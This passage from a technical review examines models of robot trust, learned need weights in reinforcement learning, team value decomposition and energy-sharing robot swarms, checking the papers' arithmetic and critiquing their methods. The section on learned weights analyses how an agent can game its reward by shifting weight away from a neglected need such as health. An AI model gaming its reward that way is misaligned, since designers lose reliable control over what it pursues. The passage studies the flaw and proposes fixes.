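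Robots grouped by relative needs entropy made the most rescues in total. They did best on the hard task but worse than robots grouped by distance on the easy one, probably because a short, safe trip depends less on a robot's condition. They also used less energy and lost less health per rescue, especially on the hard task.

This result supports the grouping method but is weak evidence about trust. The other methods used one or two facts about each robot, while relative needs entropy used seven. A fairer comparison would have included a method that added up the same seven weighted needs and sent the stronger half of each type to the hard task, without considering similarity. No such method was tested, so the advantage may have come simply from the extra information.

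### Checking the arithmetic

The calculations in this part are this reference's own and do not appear in the paper.

Dividing by the total removes the overall level of a robot's needs, so trust depends only on their proportions. A robot with needs [8.6, 12, 3] has a tenth of robot 1's value for each need, but the proportions are the same, so robot 1 trusts it perfectly.

| Partner's safety, energy and health | Condition compared with robot 1 | Robot 1's result |
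|---|---|---|
| 8.6, 12, 3 | A tenth of everything | 0 |
| 80, 115, 25 | Slightly worse | 0.0005 |
| 20, 30, 10 | Between a quarter and a third of most needs | 0.0037 |
| 86, 0, 30 | The same, but with a flat battery | Infinite |

Robot 1 therefore trusts a nearly depleted robot more than one almost as fit as itself. In the paper's example, robot 2 scores badly because health makes up a larger share of its total, not because it is in poor condition.

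This could send the wrong team into danger. Suppose all the robots are of one type and robot 1 is in perfect condition. In one team, every member has 35% of robot 1's levels, just above the point at which it would have to rest. Because the members are identical, trust within the team is perfect. The members of the other team have between 80% and 100% of each need, in slightly different proportions. Their trust is lower, so they get the easy task and the weak team drives into the radiation. Yang and Parasuraman expect the team with higher trust to be more capable, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

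Using deficits instead of levels would not solve the problem. A robot that lacks 1% of its safety and 7.5% of its charge has deficits in the same proportion as a robot that lacks 10% and 75%. A robot in perfect condition would have no deficits, so the program would have to divide by zero.

Group totals can hide even more. If two robots have needs [76, 10, 15] and [10, 110, 15], their needs add up to exactly [86, 120, 30], so robot 1 trusts the pair perfectly even though one of them is almost out of charge and the other is in serious danger.

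Yang and Parasuraman emphasise that trust can differ by direction. In their third example, the two pairs of robots rate each other, and the results are 0.0007 one way and 0.0094 the other. They take this as a sign that each group judges the other from its own point of view. However, the gap comes from rounding. The example cuts the shares off after two decimals, so the first pair's 0.487, 0.466 and 0.047 become 0.48, 0.46 and 0.04. These add up to only 0.98, while the second pair's add up to 0.99, and this difference lowers one result and raises the other. With unrounded shares and natural logarithms, as in the first two examples, the results are 0.0095 and 0.0094. (The third example appears to use base-10 logarithms, which would give about 0.0041 both ways without the rounding.)

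Two robots' trust in each other can be very unequal when one share is close to zero. If a partner's battery is flat, robot 1's result for it is infinite, while the partner's result for robot 1 is only 0.61. That might be sensible, since a robot with a flat battery is a poor companion and still has reason to rely on a healthy one. But zeros also occur in healthy robots. An observer has no carrying capacity and no supplies, so a carrier that applied the formula to it would get an infinite result and have no trust in it, even though the observer's absence would slow the carrier down by 30%.

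The simulation avoids such comparisons while it divides each type of robot separately, but makes them when it joins the types. Although the text describes a search for the two teams that differ most, the printed procedure compares half of the carriers directly with half of the suppliers and keeps the pairing with the highest result. Read literally, this procedure groups carriers with the suppliers they trust least.

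Another error in the printed procedures is more damaging. Algorithm 4 calculates a group's shares and then sorts them, so the program can no longer tell which share belongs to which need. For example, a robot with needs [80, 15, 30] is safe but short of charge, while one with [10, 120, 30] has plenty of charge but is in danger. With weights of 6, 4 and 2, their shares are [0.8, 0.1, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.8, 0.1]. Their relative needs entropy should be 1.46, about 390 times the result for robots 1 and 2. After sorting, both lists become [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] and the result is 0, so the program treats robots with opposite needs as identical.

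The worked examples do not reveal this problem because all their shares are already in the same order. Yang and Parasuraman may have added the sort by mistake when they wrote up their program. If the simulation also included it, the teams that did so well on the hard task did not necessarily consist of robots with similar needs.

Even a correct program would not always put similar robots together, because it maximises the difference between teams. Suppose four suppliers have equal total needs, with energy making up 10%, 50%, 50% and 90% of them and health the rest. The difference between teams is largest when the 10% robot is paired with one of the 50% robots and the 90% robot with the other. This separates the two 50% robots, which trust each other perfectly.

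The rates of damage also suggest that radiation played a small part in the results. A carrier that started with 90% health would have to take 200,000 steps through radiation to fall to 30%, which would use up nine full batteries, so radiation is very unlikely to have forced a typical carrier to rest. The standard deviation in starting health, 10%, equals the damage from about 33,000 steps of radiation. The task described as hard was probably difficult mainly because of its distance and debris.

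### Are similar needs a reason for trust?

Yang and Parasuraman argue that needs act as motives, so robots with similar needs should cooperate more reliably, and that teams of similar robots can use each member's abilities fully. The argument has some merit, because a team with one nearly empty battery may have to wait for that robot or leave it behind, whereas robots that run down at the same rate can plan a trip together and recharge afterwards. Comparing needs also works between robots that have never met, so a newcomer does not need a track record before others will work with it.

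Two robots with the same needs may compete for the same resource, even though this measure gives them high trust in each other. Suppose two robots both have needs [80, 15, 30] and there is only one charger nearby. Their trust in each other is perfect, but both will head for the charger, and one will have to wait or run out of power. A robot with needs [10, 120, 30] does not need the charger and could take over some of their work, which makes it a more useful partner in this respect, but they trust it less because its needs are different. The simulation would have shown such rivalry only indirectly, because it measured rescues and the energy and health spent on them.

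Similar priorities seem a better reason for trust than similar conditions. If a partner also ranks safety first, it will probably turn back at the same hazards, and a robot can plan for that. The formula takes priorities into account when the weights differ. If another robot had exactly robot 1's levels but weights of 2, 4 and 6 instead of 6, 4 and 2, robot 1's result for it would be 0.24, more than 60 times its result for robot 2. But when all the robots share the same weights, as in the worked examples, the measure compares only their conditions, so a difference in trust reflects which robots have been driving or taking damage.

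Other researchers mostly measure trust differently. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 models that robots use to judge how far they can trust others or how far others trust them. It defines trust broadly as the willingness to rely on another party's actions without controlling them. A widely used account in psychology bases this willingness on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

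Relative needs entropy is a poor measure of ability, benevolence and integrity. Battery charge and health affect a robot's ability, but the formula discards their overall level. Similar needs do not make a partner benevolent, because a robot can know exactly what another one needs and still ignore it when making decisions. The formula also doesn't account for broken promises, which bear on integrity. A robot that abandoned its team in the last round gets the same result as one that stayed, provided their needs are now the same. A dishonest robot could even copy another robot's figures into its own messages and receive a perfect trust score. This may not matter among cooperative robots with one designer, but it would in a team of robots from different owners.

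Yang's later survey repeats the measure unchanged. According to the survey, safe and stable cooperation, including with people, requires a shared way of describing needs. But the survey also describes trust as a rational decision based on learning from previous experience, and relative needs entropy does not take experience into account.

The largest group of models in the review by Vinanzi and colleagues adds up weighted factors, which usually describe the trusted party's performance, such as its success rate, speed or attention. In one of the review's examples, a robot helps somebody set a table. If the person often drops dishes, the robot can offer to carry them and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery, which it still trusts them to do. The review also covers experiments by Rishwaraj and Ponnambalam in which a group of robots searched for targets and reported their findings to one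 another. Some of the robots had faulty sensors, so the others had to learn whose reports to trust, and comparing battery levels would not have helped them do that.

One model in the review, by Rutard, Sigaud and Chetouani, does base trust on similarity. A learning agent solves mazes with advice from teachers of varying ability, and trusts a teacher more when the two put similar values on the same moves in the same situations. Similar judgements about what to do bear more directly on whether to follow advice than similar needs would. But a beginner may wrongly distrust an expert who disagrees with it.

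### Trust learned from results

An agent can also base its trust on how things turn out when it deals with others. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, describe Emergent Trust Learning, a method that researchers can attach to an ordinary reinforcement learner. Each agent earns reward only for its own gains, exchanges no messages and does not keep track of who the others are. It stores its trust as a number between −1 and 1, which changes after every step by

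ΔT = αs − βd + γ(T̄ − T)

Here, s is support, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how favourable the latest outcome was, and d is dissatisfaction, which reflects harm, risk or unfairness. T is the agent's current trust, and T̄ is a smoothed average of its trust over a longer period. The constants α, β and γ set how strongly the agent reacts to good outcomes, bad outcomes and its own history.

Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, and an agent's trust is 0.4 with a long-term average of 0.5. After a good step, with support of 0.8 and dissatisfaction of 0.1, trust rises by 0.16 − 0.03 + 0.01, to 0.54. If another agent had taken everything, with support of 0 and dissatisfaction of 1, trust would have fallen to 0.11.

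Trust then affects how much the agent experiments. If its trust is above 0.5 and the situation seems stable, it mostly repeats cooperative actions that have worked before. Otherwise it experiments more. When its trust fluctuates a lot, its rate of experimentation rises by 10% per step, up to a maximum of 90%. When trust is steady, the rate falls by only 0.5% per step. An agent that experiments 10% of the time can therefore reach the maximum in 24 steps but needs about 440 to return to its original rate. The agent also has a short-term memory for recent events and a long-term memory for everything it has done.

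Chen and colleagues tested the method in three simulated games. In the first, agents moved around a grid harvesting resources, and each harvested tile needed time to recover. Over 30 runs, agents with trust had fewer conflicts, fewer recovering tiles and more resources left at the end than agents using the same learning method without trust. Chen and colleagues report that the agents' own returns stayed competitive, but the charts for this game don't show returns.

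The second game, the Tower, is closer to a team of robots with needs. Four agents live on four floors, and a platform with four units of food descends from the top. Each agent may take zero, one or two units. Its hunger grows every round and falls when it eats, and it dies if its hunger reaches a maximum. After each round the agents move to random floors. Hunger works like a need variable, but the agents are not homeostatic, because they earn reward for every unit they eat, whether they are hungry or not, and lose a point for starving.

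Sharing is difficult here because a lone greedy agent gets more than it would by sharing. If every agent takes one unit, each gets one unit per round. If every agent tries to take two, the top two floors get two each and the others get nothing. This also averages one unit per agent over time, but each agent is hungry in half the rounds, so sharing is better for the group. However, a single greedy agent among three moderate ones gets two units on any of the top three floors and one on the bottom floor, an average of 1.75. The other three average 0.75 each.

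Agents with Emergent Trust Learning succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, while two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Monte Carlo control, never reached stable cooperation. When Chen and colleagues forced all the agents to take two units for the first 200 episodes, the success rate stayed near zero during that time, but passed 90% again after about 3,000 episodes. Recovery took about 15 times as long as the forced greed, and a robot team with real batteries might run out of power before then.

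It is less clear how much of this success came from trust itself. The success rate was high from the beginning of training, which Chen and colleagues suggest may reflect favourable starting conditions. The two standard methods also lacked the extra memory and the variable rate of experimentation. Testing a version with those features but no trust value would have separated their effects from the effect of trust.

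In the third game, the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent played 500 rounds against each of several fixed strategies, including some that changed their behaviour partway through to exploit its trust. Against a player that always defected, it lost some early rounds and then stopped cooperating. Against Tit-for-Tat, which copies the other player's last move, it settled into mostly mutual cooperation. The agent had the highest success rate of all the strategies.

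Success in this tournament meant averaging more than 2.5 points per round, regardless of the other player's score. That is impossible against a player that always defects, since the best available score is 1. Against a player that cooperates at random half the time, it requires defecting in more than two thirds of the rounds. Tit-for-Tat averages only about 2.25 against such a player. The agent's lead over Tit-for-Tat may therefore come partly from exploiting a partner that does not retaliate, which would be undesirable in a rescue team.

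Still, Emergent Trust Learning responds to whether an agent can use the shared charger, which relative needs entropy does not measure. An agent would lose trust if others kept it from charging, even if their needs were identical to its own. It would also lose trust if the charger broke down through nobody's fault. And because it does not identify the others individually, a single greedy robot could make it lose trust in the whole team.

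## Robots that learn how much each need counts

In the rescue teams and the trust measure, the designers decided which needs come first or how much each counts. Yang (2024), in *Rationality based Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent learn the weights instead. Designers of reinforcement learning systems normally fix the reward in advance, and the agent learns only a policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, but Yang's agent also adjusts part of the reward.

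Yang calls the weighted needs "innate values", although the agent learns their weights. The needs still have levels, as in the five-level hierarchy, but the levels no longer impose a strict order.

### Learning the weights and the policy together

Every action has a utility for each need, a number that measures how much the action helped or harmed that need. The reward is the weighted sum

R = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₘuₘ

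where each w is the weight of a need and each u is the utility for that need. (Yang also prints a matrix version which, read literally, multiplies one need's weight by another need's utility, but the algorithm uses the simple sum.)

Suppose robot A has weights of 0.6 for health, 0.3 for energy and 0.1 for teamwork, while robot B has weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A repair with a utility of 1 for health earns A 0.6 and B 0.1. An order to join a group task, with a utility of 1 for teamwork, earns A 0.1 and B 0.6. The two robots therefore learn to behave differently from the same events.

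The main version of the model, IV-A2C, uses three neural networks. One chooses the action, one sets the weights and one estimates the utilities. Together they give the value of a state s:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · ω(w|s) · u(s, a)

Here π is the probability of each action, ω is the weight of each need, and u is the utility. The formula treats the weights as probabilities, so none of them is negative and they add up to 1. At each step:

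1. The needs network and the policy network take the current state as input and produce the weights and an action.
2. The agent acts and receives a utility for each need.
3. The program multiplies the utilities by the weights to get the reward.
4. It adjusts both networks in whatever direction raises the value of the state.

In the other version, IV-DQN, a single network scores combinations of weights and actions. The agent chooses its weights and action together by taking the combination with the highest score, apart from occasional random choices.

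### Four games in ViZDoom

Yang tested both versions in ViZDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom. The four utilities were health, ammunition, the game's own reward (for survival time, for example) and the number of enemies killed. Each need started with a weight of 0.25.

| Scenario | Task | Available actions | Weights that IV-A2C learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the Center | Survive while monsters appear around a circular wall | 8 | Nearly everything on kills |
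| Defend the Line | Survive against monsters on the opposite side | 32 | Nearly everything on kills |
| Deadly Corridor | Pass three pairs of monsters and reach a vest | 64 | About 0.6 on the vest, 0.4 on kills |
| Arena | Survive by eliminating various enemies | 128 | Similar to the first two |

Yang compares the agent in the corridor to a military spy, and the agents in the other three games to fearless heroes. The weights in IV-DQN changed much less in the first two scenarios and stayed within a narrow range.

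Yang reports that the new models generally scored higher than four standard learning methods, DQN, DDQN, A2C and PPO. IV-DQN did best in the Arena and IV-A2C in the other three. But the weights stayed at 0.25 for the standard methods. If the scores are weighted rewards, Yang's agents have an advantage unrelated to how well they play, because eight kills earn 8 points at a weight of 1 but only 2 points at a weight of 0.25. Counting kills or survival time directly would avoid the problem.

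### How the weights can drift to an easy need

An agent that learns the weights of its needs by maximising reward can increase its reward either by meeting those needs better or by giving more weight to the ones it already meets easily.

Suppose a robot has 70% charge but only 15% health. Between jobs it has time either to recharge, which adds 30 points of charge, or to be repaired, which adds 10 points of health. The utilities are therefore 0.30 for energy and 0.10 for health.

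| Energy weight | Health weight | Reward for recharging | Reward for repair | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.09 | Repair |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Recharge |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | Recharge |

The designer might well choose the first row, because health is the need at risk. But the robot can more than triple its reward by moving to the last row. If it recharges at a fraction p of its stops, moving weight from health to energy raises its average reward when 0.30p > 0.10(1 − p), or when it recharges at more than one stop in four. A robot that starts with equal weights and tries both actions equally often will therefore shift weight from health to energy. If each job uses 30 points of charge and lowers its health by 5 points, the robot breaks down at the end of the third job with 70% of its charge left.

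The reward depends on how much an action adds, not on how much the robot has left, so the 15% health figure does not affect this calculation. The needs network takes the state as input, so it could learn to raise the health weight when health is low, but as long as repair adds less than recharging, this would lower the reward.

Looking further ahead gives the robot some protection. A broken robot earns no reward, so a robot that learns from enough breakdowns may go for repairs even with a health weight of zero. It would then be protecting itself only to earn more reward, so it would skip any repair it did not need to finish its last job.

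The choice of units also affects the weights. If the designer measures health in percentage points and energy as a fraction, a repair has a utility of 10 and a recharge still has 0.30, so the weight drifts to health instead. Yang found that training speed depended critically on the choice of utilities, and that unsuitable utilities made both the rewards and the weights fluctuate strongly.

The constraint that the weights add up to 1 does not prevent this drift. It stops the agent from increasing all its weights at once, but still allows any weight to fall to zero. For a linear reward, the best weights in a given state put everything on the need with the highest utility, unless there is a tie. The results in three of the four games look much like this. Lost health and spent ammunition only reduced the reward, so the agent could earn more by ignoring them even if it played exactly as before.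 Their weights fell to about zero, which also shows that no effective minimum was in place. (The mixed weights in the corridor may be an average, with kills counting for more near the monsters and the vest for more near the end.)

Yang's own explanation is that the agent survives by killing every threat. That is plausible in these games, because monsters do no damage once they are dead. But both explanations predict the same weights, and only a game in which hunting enemies shortens the agent's life could distinguish between them.

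A minimum weight for health would help only if it were high. In the example above, the robot prefers repair only when the health weight is above 0.75, and with a minimum that high it would also fix minor damage while its battery ran down. A drive with squared deficits and fixed, equal weights works better here. Because the robot's health is so low, repair then reduces the drive by 0.16 and recharging by only 0.09, so the robot chooses repair.

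Another solution is to judge the weights by a measure that the agent cannot reweight. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* describes a method that balances a reward for exploring against the reward for the task, giving exploration less weight when it is unnecessary. The method consistently improved performance across 61 Atari games. It was designed for curiosity rather than bodily needs, but designers could similarly judge the weights a robot gives its needs by how many jobs it completes before breaking down.

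*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) proposes a household agent with seven values adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. This agent also multiplies changes in each value by weights, but the weights come from an assigned persona, so the agent has no incentive to let them drift. For example, a simulated person who cares a lot about cleanliness cannot get a higher reward by ceasing to care about it. However, the designer still has to choose the weights.

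### From one agent to a team

*Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, 2024) extends the model to teams. Each agent earns a reward based on its own needs, but the result also depends on what the other agents do. Yang suggests grouping agents with similar needs, much as in the trust measure, or maximising the average reward across the team.

The 2024 experiments used fixed weights. They took place in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which every unit in a small battle has its own learning agent and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Two Stalkers and three Zealots fought an identical team. Yang defined three personalities by the weights on winning, shields and health:

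| Personality | Intended priority | Weights with two of the three learning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Coward | Own shields and health | 1, −2.5, −2.5 |
| Neutral | A balance | 1, −1, −1 |
| Reckless | Winning | 1, 2.5, 2.5 |

The neutral team won most often with all three learning methods: QMIX (which combines the agents' values in one network), IQL (in which each agent learns separately) and QTRAN (a more general way of combining values). With QMIX, the cowards lost more team-mates and destroyed fewer enemies, so trying to protect themselves made them less likely to survive. With IQL and QTRAN, they saved more of their team but still won less often than the neutral team. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) places this battle in the easiest of three categories, where QMIX won more than 95% of test battles.

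The weights do not quite match the agents' names. If the program multiplies the weight by the shields and health that an agent loses, a negative weight makes sense for a coward, but a positive weight would reward a reckless agent for getting hurt. Yang describes the reckless agents as merely indifferent to damage, and a weight near zero would have tested that. The reckless team may therefore have done poorly because its agents sought damage.

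In the 2025 revision, Yang connected the agents through a group value. The revised work has a publication record under the title *Innate-Values-Driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cooperative Multi-Agent Cognitive Modeling*, for an IEEE conference in Duisburg. It builds on a method that Su, Adams and Beling (2020), in *Value-Decomposition Multi-Agent Actor-Critics*, developed for StarCraft. Each agent estimates a value from what it can observe, and the program combines these estimates into one value for the team. The sum variant adds them up. The mix variant feeds them into a neural network whose weights cannot be negative. In both variants,

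∂V_group / ∂V_i ≥ 0

so the group value cannot fall when agent i's value rises and the other agents' values stay the same.

A team with a group value may win more battles because the program combines the agents' values, whether or not the agents learn how much each need counts. Su and colleagues found that otherwise identical agents won more often on all six maps when their values were added up than when they learned separately. Comparing two teams with the same group value, one with learned weights for the needs and one with fixed weights, would isolate the effect of learning the weights.

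### When a member's survival conflicts with winning

Under the rule for the group value, what is good for one member is sure to be good for the team only if the other members' values stay the same, and in a battle they rarely do. Suppose robot A can either hold a narrow passage so that B and C can escape, or retreat. Retreating may be safer for A, but it could stop B and C from escaping.

| Choice | A's value | B's value | C's value | Sum | Lowest value |
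|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds the passage | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| A retreats | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

When A retreats, its value rises from 0 to 5, but the sum falls from 18 to 15. This is consistent with the rule because B's and C's values also change. A team that maximises the sum would therefore not let A retreat, leaving A's value at 0.

A team that maximised its lowest value would save A instead. This also satisfies the rule, since raising one member's value can never reduce the minimum. A group value that adds B and C and ignores A satisfies it too, because the rule allows an agent's influence to be zero. Su and colleagues point out that the mixing network can approximate any function that never falls as its inputs rise. Training selects the function that best predicts the team's return, whether or not it protects the weakest member.

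An agent's estimated value also does not measure how well that agent is doing. In Su and colleagues' method, training compares only the combined value with the team's return. In the sum variant, adding 3 to all of A's values and subtracting 3 from all of B's would leave the total unchanged, so training would correct neither. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly notes that, in an earlier method that adds up agents' values, no agent's term is by itself an estimate of expected return.

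The standard StarCraft reward favours sacrifice. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, it counts damage to enemies, enemies killed and a bonus for winning. *Shapley Machine* (2025) gives the bonuses as 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, before scaling. If a badly damaged Zealot can raise the team's chance of winning from 60% to 70% by fighting to the death, its sacrifice adds 20 points on average, equal to the bonus for two kills. The team loses only the damage the Zealot could have done later.

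Yang's separate health need could add a penalty for the Zealot's death, provided its weight does not drift to zero as it did in ViZDoom. Even then, the Zealot's team-mates might not detect that it needed help. According to *SMACv2* (2022), which introduces a later version of the test bed, units cannot communicate explicitly during tests. They can observe only living team-mates within a limited range, so they cannot tell a distant team-mate from a dead one.

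## Swarms that give energy to failing robots

A robot that has partly failed can cause more trouble for its team-mates than one that has stopped completely. This matters most in swarms, groups of simple robots that have no leader and coordinate by reacting to their neighbours. Because neighbours react to a failing robot's signals, its flat battery can hold up healthy robots. Aina, Bagheri and Goldman (2025) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* that a single failure can critically affect the whole group's performance when robots share a cramped workspace.

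When a robot in a swarm is failing, the others can leave it behind or give it some of their own energy. Designers wrote the sharing rules for the swarms described here, but agents can also learn to share if a partner's deficit counts towards their own drive.

### How one broken robot holds a swarm in place

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) analysed how robot faults would affect a swarm that stays together by radio and surrounds a beacon, as robots might one day surround an oil spill. They considered six faults, such as dead motors or a broken sensor, and five swarm tasks, such as staying together and moving towards the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. All six serious cases involved robots that could not travel but still transmitted. Of the six faults, a robot's total breakdown did the swarm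 the least harm.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested this with ten e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots. These robots used infrared light instead of radio, and a broken one held the others back as follows:

1. Every robot flashes infrared light and keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours. Robots in direct light from the beacon keep a slightly larger distance than those in shadow, which makes the whole swarm drift towards the beacon.
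2. A robot that has not had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds turns towards the centre of the swarm, which it estimates from the flashes around it.
3. One robot's motors fail. It stays where it is but keeps flashing.
4. Robots that move on still include its flashes in their estimates of the centre, so they turn back towards it.
5. The swarm gets away only if its drift towards the beacon is stronger than this pull.

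A robot that fails completely stops flashing, so the others drive around it. Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the swarm took to leave failed robots behind, in ten runs for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if the failure caused no delay | 328 seconds |
| One robot, completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots, completely | 453 seconds |
| One robot, motors only | 879 seconds |
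| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 seconds, with four of the ten runs never reaching the beacon |

One robot with dead motors delayed the swarm by 551 seconds, about nine times as long as a completely dead robot did. Even when the swarm escaped from two robots with dead motors, it sometimes left up to three healthy robots circling them.

Adding more robots does not help, because a larger swarm moves more slowly and has farther to go before its last member is clear of a broken robot. Bjerknes and Winfield estimate that each added robot lengthens the escape by 87.9 seconds. They assume that each robot fails once in eight hours on average and that a swarm can cope if up to 10% of its members fail. A swarm of 40 would need about 59 minutes to get clear. Between four and five more robots would fail in that time on average, and the swarm can cope with only four, so its chance of success is about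 one half. Bjerknes and Winfield extrapolated these figures from trials with ten robots, but the general argument holds wherever failures accumulate faster than the swarm can get clear of them.

Both studies recommend something like an immune response, in which healthy robots detect a partly failed neighbour and isolate it from the rest.

### Feeding a failed robot inside a ring of donors

Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016), in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, developed a self-healing response for robots that run short of power. Like broken motors, a low battery can leave a robot signalling but unable to move, because signalling needs much less energy than driving. When the researchers let four e-puck robots run down, the robots kept signalling for 26 to 30 minutes after their wheels stopped. A swarm could wait for such a robot to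 stop signalling and become an ordinary obstacle, but that would take about half an hour and lose a robot that only needed charging.

The researchers tested the sharing rules only in simulation. Ten robots started with 5,000 joules each and needed at least 500 to move. After 100 seconds, the researchers cut the energy of one to five robots to 500 joules and stopped them. The swarm succeeded if its centre came within 5 centimetres of the beacon in 1,000 seconds. Without sharing, it arrived after about 700 seconds with one failed robot and 850 with two, but never arrived with three.

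| Sharing rule | Who gives | How much each gives | Failures the swarm overcame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest donor | The nearest healthy robot, which cannot refuse | Up to 1,500 joules | Two |
| Three donors | Three nearby robots, preferably those with the most energy | A third of what the failed robot needs | Two |
| Granuloma | As many robots as the need requires, nearest first | Enough to add up to the need | Five |

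A granuloma is a cluster of immune cells that forms around an infected cell, which attracts them with chemical signals. The robot version works in a similar way:

1. The failing robot calculates how much energy it lacks and broadcasts this figure to all robots within a fixed radius.
2. Those robots reply with their positions and energy levels.
3. The nearest one drives over. If it can give enough, the failing robot stops asking. Otherwise it keeps asking until the offers add up to what it needs.
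4. The donors surround the robot and transfer the energy.
5. All the other robots treat the group as an obstacle and carry on towards the beacon. On physical robots, a green light on the donors and the recipient would tell them to do so.

The granuloma rule got the swarm significantly closer to the beacon with three failures than the nearest-donor rule (p = 0.035) or the three-donor rule (p = 0.008). The differences were clearer with four or five failures (p < 0.001). With two failures, the published statistics appear to show the three-donor rule doing better than the granuloma rule (p = 0.03), although the text reports no difference.

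Under the nearest-donor rule, one robot had to supply all the energy a failed robot needed, and some donors then failed too. With three failures, half the swarm was down to the 500-joule minimum after 900 seconds. Using three donors spreads the load but requires more dockings. If five failed robots each need 1,500 joules from five healthy ones, each healthy robot gives up 1,500 joules on average under either rule, but using three donors per failed robot raises the number of dockings from five to 15. Timmis and colleagues found that the robots got in one another's way. They also write that three donors did significantly better than one when three or more robots failed, but their p-values of 0.43, 0.09 and 0.88 do not support this.

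The granuloma rule both matched the number of donors to the need and made the rest of the swarm ignore the failed robot. Ignoring a failed robot removes the pull that holds the swarm back, whether or not it receives energy. A trial in which the robots ignored their failed neighbours without giving them energy would have separated the two effects.

### Taking turns in the dangerous place

Emperor penguins huddle against the Antarctic cold to share body heat. Mina applied this behaviour to a simulated convoy of robots in a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, *Social Behavior Based Collaborative Self-Organization in Multi-Robot Systems*. The robots passed energy wirelessly to their neighbours through induction coils. They also kept changing places so that each had an equal chance of being in the middle, where travel used the least energy. With both measures, the convoy travelled more than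 four times as far as it did with neither, and no robot failed. The comparison does not show how much each measure contributed.

Mina also addressed the crowding problem in groups without a fixed formation. Robots with more energy spread out through the group so that no single donor had too many neighbours low on energy. Energy levels evened out 23% to 55% faster with this spacing than without it, and the gain was largest when the starting distribution was skewed.

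A huddle can protect robots from damage as well as from running out of energy. If something harmful comes from one direction, Mina's robots on the exposed side move along the edge of the group to the sheltered side, and others take their place. To find shelter, they estimate where robots lose health most slowly, using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts values between measured points.

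Rotation spreads damage across the swarm, though it may not reduce the total. Suppose ten robots each fail after 100 points of damage, and the two on the exposed side take 5 points a minute. If nobody moves and failed robots give no shelter, two robots fail every 20 minutes. Only four are left after an hour, too few for a swarm like the e-pucks, which needs at least five to move towards a beacon. If the robots rotate evenly, each takes 1 point a minute on average, and all ten are still working after an hour and a half. But they all fail at around 100 minutes, so the designers need to end the mission or start repairs before then.

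### What is lost when robots share charge

Biologists call the passing of food from one animal to another trophallaxis, and roboticists use the same word when robots pass charge to each other. Liu, Deferme and colleagues demonstrated it in *CapBot* with physical robots that store energy in supercapacitors. These charge in seconds and drive a robot for 51 minutes at top speed. To share energy, two CapBots drive together until their bumpers touch. The software then closes a switch, and charge flows from the robot with the higher voltage to the other until the voltages are equal. The first 80% of the transfer takes less than 16 seconds.

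Much of the energy does not arrive. Liu and colleagues measured the loss in minutes of driving at top speed.

| Donor's voltage | Recipient's voltage | Donor loses | Recipient gains | Share that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 V | 0 V | 36 minutes | 12 minutes | 33% |
| 3 V | 1.5 V | 22 minutes | 18 minutes | 82% |
| 1.5 V | 0 V | 9 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 20% |

They describe the process as less than 50% efficient, but the middle row is well above that. The energy in a capacitor is proportional to the square of its voltage. If a donor at voltage V_d and an identical recipient at V_r meet at the average of the two, the share of the donor's lost energy that arrives is

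(V_d + 3V_r) / (3V_d + V_r)

This gives one third for an empty recipient and 71% for a recipient at half the donor's voltage. The measured minutes differ partly because a CapBot needs at least 0.6 volts to run, so an empty robot cannot use some of the charge it receives.

Helping a robot before it runs flat therefore takes much less effort. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports a similar finding for gradual faults in general: repairing robots before a fault hindered the swarm worked as well as or better than reacting afterwards in almost all cases. The swarm that Timmis and colleagues simulated waited until a robot was down to a tenth of its energy and could no longer move.

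Exchanging whole batteries avoids the electrical loss. In *Randomized Robot Trophallaxis*, Ngo and Schiøler describe the CISSbot, a robot that pushes a charged battery into another robot. This requires a more complicated machine, with eight battery boxes and a small motorised pusher for each.

### When a gift strands both robots

Suppose a robot's battery runs out where the drive to the charger takes 20% of a full battery. A helper uses 5% to reach it, and half of the energy the helper transfers is lost. The helper must give 40% so that the stranded robot receives the 20% it needs, and keep another 20% for its own trip to the charger. Both robots can reach the charger only if the helper sets out with at least 65%.

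More generally, the helper's starting charge must be at least

c + r + (r − s)/η

where c is the cost of reaching the stranded robot, r is what each robot needs to get to the charger, s is what the stranded robot has left and η is the share of the gift that arrives. With no losses, the helper in this example would need only 45%. If a third of the energy arrived, as when a full CapBot feeds an empty one, it would need 85%.

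A helper that starts with 50% cannot save both, and the outcome depends on how much it gives.

| Gift | Helper has left | Recipient has | Robots that reach the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no detour | 50% | 0% | Helper |
| 25% | 20% | 12.5% | Helper |
| 30% | 15% | 15% | Neither |
| 40% | 5% | 20% | Recipient |

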